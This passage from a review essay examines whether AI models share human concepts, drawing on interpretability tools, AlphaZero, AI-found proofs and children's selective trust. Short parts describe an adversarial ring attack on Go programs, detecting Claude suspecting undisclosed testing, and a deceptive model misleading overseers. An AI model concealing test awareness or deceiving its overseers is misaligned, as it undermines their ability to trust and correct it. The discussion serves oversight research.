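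A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary of features for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, reserving some features for each model and letting the models share the rest. The models seemed to have much in common. A direction that made Llama flatter its users had the same effect on Qwen when translated through the shared features. The reserved features included one in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Adjusting the Qwen feature could turn the model's censorship of sensitive topics on or off.

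In this comparison, 5 per cent of the features were exclusive to one model, but Jiralerspong and Bricken chose that figure before training. On artificial data with a known answer, their method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives. They also discarded features they could not interpret before scoring exclusivity, so a concept with no human counterpart could not appear in the results. A concept whose feature is exclusive to one model may still be recoverable in the other, even if the other does not use it. For example, Llama can presumably describe the Chinese government's view of Taiwan, even if none of its features push its answers towards that view.

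Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, instead followed individual models through training, using saved copies of three models with about a billion parameters each. They measured how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form, as in "the scientists say". The accuracy of one model, Pythia, rose from chance to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text. The table divides some features' influence on Pythia's choices among three stages of training.

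| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

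The preposition feature seems to have been added, while the compound-noun feature seems to have appeared and later disappeared. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models gradually replace features tied to particular tokens or languages with more general ones, much as children learn to group animals and plants as living things. But a score of zero means only that a feature had stopped affecting the choice of verb, and the model may still have used it for something else. The "woman" feature almost dropped out and then recovered, which fits disuse better than loss. Bayazit and colleagues also annotated only the ten most influential features at each stage, so these examples show that features can fall out of use but not how many do.

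### Whether different models converge

Researchers can also compare how two models arrange the same items without identifying any individual features. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported convergence even between models trained on images and models trained on text. If they are right, this would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, since very different learners would be arriving at similar concepts.

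*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and on many measures, longer lists look more alike even if they are random. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances to score well by luck.

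To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layer. Doing this many times gave them a threshold, *τ*, that chance alone exceeds no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the original score is *s* and a perfect score is 1, the corrected score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

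or zero if *s* is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an apparently respectable score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

They applied this correction to 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Before the correction, a common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with model size. Another measure, based on neighbours, takes the ten items most similar to each item according to each model and counts how many appear on both lists. Chance agreement on this measure is only about 1 per cent, however large the models are. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction.

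Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are alike, but not about how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a weaker version of the Platonic one. Shi, Han and colleagues make a similar criticism in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). They rank kinds of agreement from weak to strong, and point out that the Platonic claim is near the strong end while the evidence for it, shared neighbours, is near the weak end. Gröger and colleagues left open how to interpret strong agreement about neighbours combined with weak agreement overall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) addresses that question by examining relations and distances separately, both among neighbours and across the whole set of items.

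Two models can agree about which items are neighbours without sharing a concept. Two people could rank a hundred plans by risk in the same order, so that every plan has the same neighbours on both lists, and still set different cutoffs for "safe". The test also used captioned pictures, which can't show much about concepts such as honesty, and its language models, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, are years behind current ones.

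Even if the concepts of different AI models converged completely, that would not bring them closer to people's concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could independently arrive at the same distinction without people having a concept for it. They also describe a more hopeful proposal, that the features different networks share are the ones most likely to match activity in human brains.

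### Reading times

Psychologists can use surprisal to compare a language model's predictions with a reader's. A word's surprisal is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives the word after the preceding text, so less likely words have higher surprisal. People tend to spend longer on surprising words, so researchers can check how well a model's surprisals predict reading times.

Better language models at first gave better predictions of human reading times, but the trend reversed as models continued to improve. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that reading times are best predicted by models whose word predictions resemble simple statistics about short runs of words. It also describes earlier work by Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler, who added the frequencies of single words and word pairs to their analysis. This improved reading-time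 predictions more for stronger models, which suggests that stronger models' surprisals miss more of the effect that word frequency has on readers.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reviews possible explanations. Large models predict rare words far better than people. An obscure botanist's surname may slow a reader down, but a model that has learned which species the botanist named may predict it easily. Large models' surprisals also predict too little reading time for names and too much for function words such as "of". Most of this work used English, and the pattern may vary with the kind of text.

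The rise and fall resembles Olah's curve, but it doesn't show that large models have alien concepts. A model can know more surnames than human readers do and still have the same concept of a surname. Similarly, an adult who can guess how a picture book will end is a poor guide to what will surprise a four-year-old, even though both understand every word in the same way, or nearly the same way.

A model may also contain information about human reading that its final predictions don't reflect. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) tested two small models, GPT-2 and mGPT, against eye-tracking data in five languages. The models' early layers predicted how long readers first looked at a word better than surprisal did, but surprisal better predicted the total time they spent on it. Results from two small models can't establish whether the largest ones keep this information, but a poor fit between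 surprisal and reading times would not show that they had lost it.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In chess, researchers have found concepts that a program uses and grandmasters lack. The reverse also occurs, in the board game Go. A group of connected stones in Go survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, and an opponent captures it by filling the last of those points. Beginners soon learn to check whether a group is in danger. The strongest Go programs beat every human professional, but some of them fail to recognize the danger when the group forms a large ring.

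Researchers discovered the weakness by training a second program to beat a superhuman Go program. The attacker lets its opponent build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds it. The stronger program keeps rating its position as winning until it is too late to save the group, although a human amateur can see the danger. The attacker is otherwise a weak player and loses to amateurs. People have since learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

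These programs' concept of a group in danger seems to be different from the amateur's, rather than the same concept misapplied to an unusual shape. The amateur's concept applies to a group of any shape, because it depends on whether the group can keep or gain empty points. The programs' concept almost always gives the same answer, because it agrees with the amateur's on ordinary shapes, but it differs on large rings. Barbara Dosher's son similarly agreed with her about baby pigeons and cows until she asked about worms.

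The missing concept is recoverable in principle, since the board and the rules determine whether a group can survive. Looking further ahead reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. Developers have also trained programs on examples of the attack, but researchers have then found new versions that work. These programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, so if neither side tries the attack, a program isn't penalized for misjudging rings. Language models have an advantage because they learn from text by people who have the human concepts, but they too may have substitutes that fail only in situations their training rarely covers.

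### Concepts with no human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that a model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations: patterns that researchers could locate in a model, switch on and off, and link to its behaviour without being able to say what the patterns stand for. The term excludes ideas that people haven't had yet but could understand once someone explained them.

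Smell shows how a model might develop something like this. A model called the Principal Odor Map arranges molecules in a space learned from data. Their positions predict how they smell to people and how the nerve cells of distantly related animals respond to them. People can smell many of the differences between these molecules but have few words for them. An electronic nose, which records how an array of gas sensors reacts over time, may pick up differences that people can't smell.

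Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a network has more possible distinctions than people can describe. For example, a network of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Any set of these states counts as a property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. A property can be specified by marking each state as in or out, which takes 1,024 bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than properties, so fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

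The argument is stronger if the units can take any value on a continuous scale, because the number of states is then infinite. By Cantor's theorem, there are always more sets of states than states, so here there are too many sets to list even in an endless sequence. Finite descriptions can be listed in such a sequence, so some properties have no finite description in any language.

But nearly all these properties are arbitrary collections of states that make no difference to what the network does. The same count applies to a panel of ten light switches, which has no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that only experiments can show which distinctions a trained model uses. The infinite version is even less relevant to real models. A model's code and weights are a finite description of everything it computes, so it can't be using a distinction that has no finite description.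 But that description runs to billions of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading it. For an overseer, it matters whether the distinctions a model uses have descriptions short enough for a person to follow.

Existing research can't settle this because its methods favor concepts that people can already name. To find a representation of deception, for example, researchers typically collect texts that they consider deceptive and texts that they consider honest, record the model's internal state for each, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. This procedure can test for deception, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought of. Other methods begin with a written description of a personality trait, or score each unit against a fixed list of objects and textures. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but researchers usually judge the resulting features by whether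 a person can name them.

Researchers have found mostly familiar concepts in AI models, which Pierucci and colleagues compare to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. The reason may be where researchers looked, or that familiar concepts really are common in models. Both explanations fit the findings so far, so we can't tell from them which is right.

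Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for xeno-representations by starting with patterns that recur across many inputs and have specific effects when altered, then checking whether attempts to label them keep giving different results. This would be a fairer search, but labels could also be unstable because a dictionary has failed to separate, for example, three ordinary features and produced a mixture that nobody can name. Pierucci and colleagues would therefore want independent methods to find the same pattern.

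### How much a model's internal activity can be put into words

Two tools from 2026 put numbers on how much of a model's internal state language can capture. One is the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions left out much of the detail in Denamganaï's tests. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge it by how well its second network can rebuild an internal state from the first network's description:

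fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt state) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Training the two networks on summaries of the text the model had been reading gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training to improve the reconstruction raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

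Much of a high score can come from information about the text the model has just read, so these results do not show that people can understand 60 to 80 per cent of the model's thoughts. The second network starts as a copy of the model, so it already contains information about which internal states go with which kinds of text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one version of the tool scored about 0.8, but its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens of the original text. A network given only the last 12 tokens, with no description, scored 0.64.

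The descriptions are still useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the writer for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. But the descriptions also contain many false details, such as the name of a book the text never mentions. They are more reliable about general themes. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, which is evidence against a private code between the two networks.

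The score was lower for Opus 4.6 than for two smaller models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. But the descriptions of Opus did best on four of the five tests of how informative they were, and the three tools had different amounts of training. The lower score is therefore not clear evidence that the stronger model's concepts were harder to put into words, as Olah's curve might lead one to expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution against treating the results as a comparison of model sizes.

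*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the other tool, the Jacobian lens, which identifies what a model is ready to output. For each token in the model's vocabulary, researchers find the direction in the model's internal state that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They then check which of these directions are active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 were typically active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the internal state.

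This small part has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers recorded the model's state when someone asked about a particular concept, and split the pattern for that concept into the part the lens could read, which made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its answer by swapping in the pattern for another item. With both parts scaled to equal strength, the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the rest.

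The lens's 10 per cent and the autoencoder's 60 to 80 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. The lens figure counts only activity along directions for single tokens. The autoencoder figure counts anything its second network can infer from a whole paragraph, even grammatical details that the paragraph doesn't mention. Neither figure measures the share of a model's concepts that people have. Most of the activity outside the lens's range could still represent familiar concepts, and the features there seem to be mainly low-level ones that track syntax and similar matters. The basic lens also misses any concept that takes more than one token to name.

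A model can also use a concept that people have without being ready to name it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage set in the past. When it was asked for the next word, it answered in the correct tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When it was asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. An overseer who relied on the lens would have missed the concept in the first case, even though the model used it in both.

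Naming a state correctly is also difficult. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to detect when Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The tool's descriptions mentioned tests more often when the model was being tested, and less often when the researchers made the test more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state that tracked only whether a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark would respond the same way. "This is a test" and "this looks artificial" are both ordinary human concepts, but only one of them applies when a real request looks artificial or a test looks real.

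## Teaching people concepts that only the AI has

If a model uses a concept that people lack, existing words may not describe it well, and people may have to learn the concept. Researchers have tried to teach such concepts most directly in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that it still acquired many human chess concepts, which researchers can predict accurately from its network's activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

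### Finding the concepts

AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search follows moves and replies several steps ahead until it settles on a line of play. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and that AlphaZero prefers one line to another partly because the concept is more present in it. Let z⁺(t) be the network's activity *t* moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) its activity at the same depth in a rejected line. They looked for a vector *v* with

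v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step *t*

while keeping the sum of the sizes of its entries as small as possible. This makes most entries zero, so *v* depends on only a small part of the network's activity. They reversed the inequality for things AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

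Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first kept only concepts that another AI could learn. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

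The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions used, those from AlphaZero's set reproduced the concept's direction better than the same number from the human set. Fewer than one in fifty candidate concepts passed both filters.

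However, the novelty filter compares games rather than players' knowledge. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but seldom play it because it is too risky in a timed game against a human.

### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had won a world championship title of some kind. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

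| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Gains and losses are in whole puzzles, so the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these results. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

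Schut and colleagues report no control condition for the grandmasters, although they had one for the AI students. Someone who has just studied a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may start looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that elite players routinely look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped settle the question.

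A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues note that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another, so the grandmasters may have learned more than their scores show. But a player could also find the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's.

### New concepts or new uses of old ones

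The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever", "something new" and "very complicated". In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a black pawn to advance and attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, and in one continuation White could then sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage, which would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

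Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero pushed a pawn in front of its own king, a move the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

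The preprint also describes a failure with a concept that involved gaining space while down a pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle of this kind before the lesson, but rejected its move in another afterwards because Black seemed able to keep the extra pawn.

Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ in when they consider an idea relevant. Human players learn rules such as bringing the king to safety early, and AlphaZero seems less bound by them. If so, the grandmasters mostly learned to use familiar concepts in unfamiliar positions. That would be a smaller change than the one a child makes when learning to distinguish weight from density, which requires a new concept.

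The study shows at most that some of the best players in the world can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had first selected concepts that another AI could learn. They also looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction, in a game with fixed rules.

### Invented words

The grandmasters had to learn from examples because nobody had words for these concepts. Hewitt and colleagues, who wanted a new name for the "sentiment neuron", propose inventing words for such cases. They accept that a long enough description might replace any word, but it would be hard to build on. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could hardly have come up with "houseboat". A good word leaves out the right amount of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one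 table would almost never apply, and "thing" conveys very little because it applies to everything.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the proposal on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. They added a new word and adjusted only that word's numbers until requests using it produced responses like those in a set of examples. They did this for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its usual answers to the examples.

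The researchers then asked the model what the new words meant. To check its explanations, they replaced the new word in a request with the model's own description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Long descriptions produced 83 per cent of the intended change on average, while the best single-word synonyms produced 39 per cent.

One of the new words stood for single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median response fell from 37 sentences to 4.

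Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonym" for a word that has the same effect on a model as another word, though people see the two as unrelated. Because such synonyms exist, their check on explanations shows that an explanation works on a model, but not that it would help a person. For example, someone who learned only that a new word meant "lack" would be unlikely to expect it to produce short answers. The researchers also chose most of the concepts themselves, so the experiments mainly taught human concepts to a model. The closest they came to a machine's own concept was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. They tested that word by measuring the model's behaviour, not what anyone had learned from it.

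### Predicting the machine's concept

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a way to test whether a person has learned a machine's concept. They treat the concept as a function that gives a value for any case, such as whether the model would rate an answer as good. The person studies the concept, perhaps by discussing it with the model, and then predicts its value in new cases. For example, someone who has learned that a model gives flowery language higher ratings should be better at predicting which answers it will rate highly. Where nobody can look up the concept's true value, Kim and colleagues would measure whether the person gets better at a task, such as winning chess games.

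The AlphaZero study used a test of the second kind. Every puzzle in the final round illustrated a concept the player had studied, so the player never had to recognise that a concept did not apply. Since the researchers could calculate whether a position fitted a concept, they could have mixed in positions that didn't and asked the grandmasters to tell them apart. Scoring by accuracy alone could mislead, because if a concept applies to 5 positions in 100, a player who always answers "no" will be right 95 per cent of the time.

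Even a perfect score would not show that the learner has the machine's concept. In the four-block example, an adult predicted every use of the child's "heavy" with an artificial rule containing an "or". The score would also depend on which cases the test included. Someone could learn to predict how a superhuman Go program judges ordinary groups of stones and still be surprised by its mistakes about large rings.

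Kim and colleagues also warn that learning through conversation depends on a cooperative model. They think inspecting a model's internal workings may be better for high-stakes safety work, where the model might be deceptive. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its behavior accurately, so it could unintentionally teach someone the wrong account of its own concept.

### Mathematicians and AI-found proofs

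Mathematics is a harder case, because in 2026 AI systems solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", well enough to work it out again from the idea. For example, someone who knows that two odd numbers never have an even product can tell without a calculator that 131 times 137 isn't four million. A computer can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, but understanding the proof in this sense takes more than that.

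In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With a square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter proof and their reflections the same month in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

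Most of the ideas were already known. The square grid comes from a simple number system, built from whole numbers and the square root of −1. The AI used increasingly complicated number systems and then projected their points onto the plane. Mathematicians had long known how to construct suitable families of these systems, and had used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The new idea was to let the complexity of the number system grow without limit. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, thinks AI systems have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

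Alon and colleagues also found parts of the AI's argument needlessly subtle. The argument controlled the behaviour of many prime numbers, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed after reading it that a single prime is enough. They also replaced one of the AI's constructions with a simpler one and could not tell why the AI had used its own. These simplifications probably lost nothing, but they show how people could lose an unfamiliar idea when they restate an AI's argument in their own terms. The explicit ε in the shorter proof is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians substantially improved the AI's result within weeks, which suggests that they had understood it in Buzzard's sense.

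The zeros of the zeta function govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that their real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker statement, with 7/8 as the limit, on 6 October 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported 13 days later that experts had worked through the proof. It needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

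Dunn had an advantage as a reader, because the proof relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) strengthened the result the same month, but that paper is less clear evidence of human understanding, since OpenAI's coding agent helped search for the improvements. The proofs that people understand quickly may also be unusually easy to understand. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of the 722 preprints in OpenAI's release as unreadable.

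Some AI proofs come with a record of how the system found them. Claude generated more than 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis, none of which became even a partial proof. But the work led to a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from a previous record of about 42 per cent. *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) describes the search in an appendix, and a companion document reconstructs the main runs in 95 pages. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics and human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument.

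### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with no paper to explain it. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version runs to 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge expects to be unnecessary. Alpöge does not fully understand the proof himself. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

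Mathematicians have at least begun to understand how the proof is organized. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. It places the difficulty in one estimate about sums over prime numbers, from which the hypothesis follows by well-understood steps. The estimate uses theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. The argument chains together an unusually large number of them, roughly √x for primes up to about *x*, or about 1,000 when *x* is a million.

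Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new branch of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. A new connection would still fit what people have found.

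It is too early to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Hundreds of mathematicians heard Jack Thorne discuss it in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but nobody has yet published an explanation that a person could hold in mind. A long chain of familiar steps may or may not follow a simple pattern that nobody has noticed. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a book about another long AI-made proof, says that a long computation does not show that a new theory has emerged. That proof is long because it uses a new estimate to overcome each obstacle, and according to the book, many of these steps will probably merge or disappear once people understand the main ideas.

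If the Riemann proof contains a new concept, people can already express it in principle, because everything in a Lean proof rests on explicit definitions. But if the definition takes thousands of pages to unpack, nobody can learn it until someone finds a shorter description or divides it into useful parts, as teachers do with density.

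## Judging a more capable mind without sharing its concepts

Overseers may have to decide whether to act on an AI system's answer long before anyone can explain the concepts behind it. Children are often in a similar position. They can't check what adults tell them about germs or the shape of the Earth, but they can judge how trustworthy the adults are, and psychologists have studied how they do it.

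### How children choose whom to believe

*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, one person named familiar objects correctly and another got them all wrong. The two then gave different names for an object the child had never seen. Four-year-olds tended to accept the name from the person who had been right, but three-year-olds had no clear preference. When the unreliable person instead said they didn't know the familiar names, children of both ages preferred the person who did.

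Few real informants are always right or always wrong. For *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues therefore showed children pairs of women with mixed records. Each woman named four familiar objects, such as a ball and a shoe, and then some unfamiliar ones. The table shows how often children accepted the name that the more accurate woman gave to an unfamiliar object. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

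| Familiar objects named correctly | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 50% | 80% |

The three-year-olds did better than those in the 2005 study, perhaps because the experimenters mentioned the colours of the women's shirts, which made the women easier to tell apart. But the three-year-olds seemed to reject anyone who had made even one mistake, so they had no way to choose when both women had made mistakes. Four-year-olds seemed to compare how often each woman was wrong. In a second experiment, they also accepted more names from a woman who had been right three times out of four than from one who had been right once.

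The children couldn't check the new names, but they could check the familiar ones because they already knew what a ball was. In *How Children Learn From Others*, Sobel and Finiasz describe two theories of how children become selective. Children may start by trusting everyone and gradually learn scepticism. Or they may treat what people say as evidence from the start, and get better at judging it mainly because they come to know more. In the 63 papers reviewed, even the youngest children seemed selective about whose words they learned, but an explicit understanding of who is a good source developed later. On either theory, someone can use a track record to judge a source only if they already know some of the answers.

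Children also use what they know about people's jobs. Lutz and Keil found in 2002 that three-year-olds would rather ask a car mechanic than a doctor about fixing a bicycle. Four- and five-year-olds can also tell which of two familiar experts would understand the science behind a problem, but they struggle with unfamiliar kinds of experts.

### Confident speakers and incomplete answers

Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women who disagreed about unfamiliar animals. Children who knew nothing else about the women sided with the more confident one 59 per cent of the time. Other children had first heard the confident woman make mistakes, such as saying that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman was right. The younger half of this group still sided with the confident woman about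 half the time, but the older half did so only 32 per cent of the time.

A more careful judge considers whether someone's confidence matches their accuracy. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two witnesses who each made one true statement and one false one. One sounded sure both times, and the other sounded sure only when she was right. When both then made more confident statements, adults believed the second witness. Five- and six-year-olds believed the first, and so did adults whose attention was divided.

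Children also judge people by their manner and motives. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined the results of 51 studies and found that children aged four to six put knowledge ahead of qualities such as kindness, but three-year-olds did not. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that children start to distrust people whose interests conflict with their own, such as opponents in a game, from about age five.

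An informant can also mislead without saying anything false. In experiments published by Hyowon Gweon and colleagues in 2014 and described in MIT News' *The whole truth*, six- and seven-year-olds played with a toy until they had found everything it could do. The toy had one function for some children and four for others. A puppet then taught another puppet about the toy by demonstrating one function. Children who knew that the toy had three more functions rated the teacher much lower than the other children did. They also explored a new toy more thoroughly after the same teacher demonstrated one of its functions.

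Younger children need more help to notice an omission. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, found that four- and five-year-olds gave a lower rating to a teacher who left out some of a toy's functions only if they had first seen a teacher who showed them all. They may have had trouble imagining a better lesson. Even the older children could judge the teacher only because they had already found the missing functions. An overseer who doesn't know what an AI system has left out is in a worse position.

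Young children can keep trusting someone who misleads them, even when they find out the truth every time. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal et al., 2010), an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups and then misled three-year-olds about where it was. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*, the adult told 16 of the children that it was under the wrong cup, and nine of them never found it in eight attempts. Other children saw the adult silently put an arrow on the wrong cup and soon learned to look under the other one. In a second study, children were more likely to believe a misleading speaker they could see than one they could only hear.

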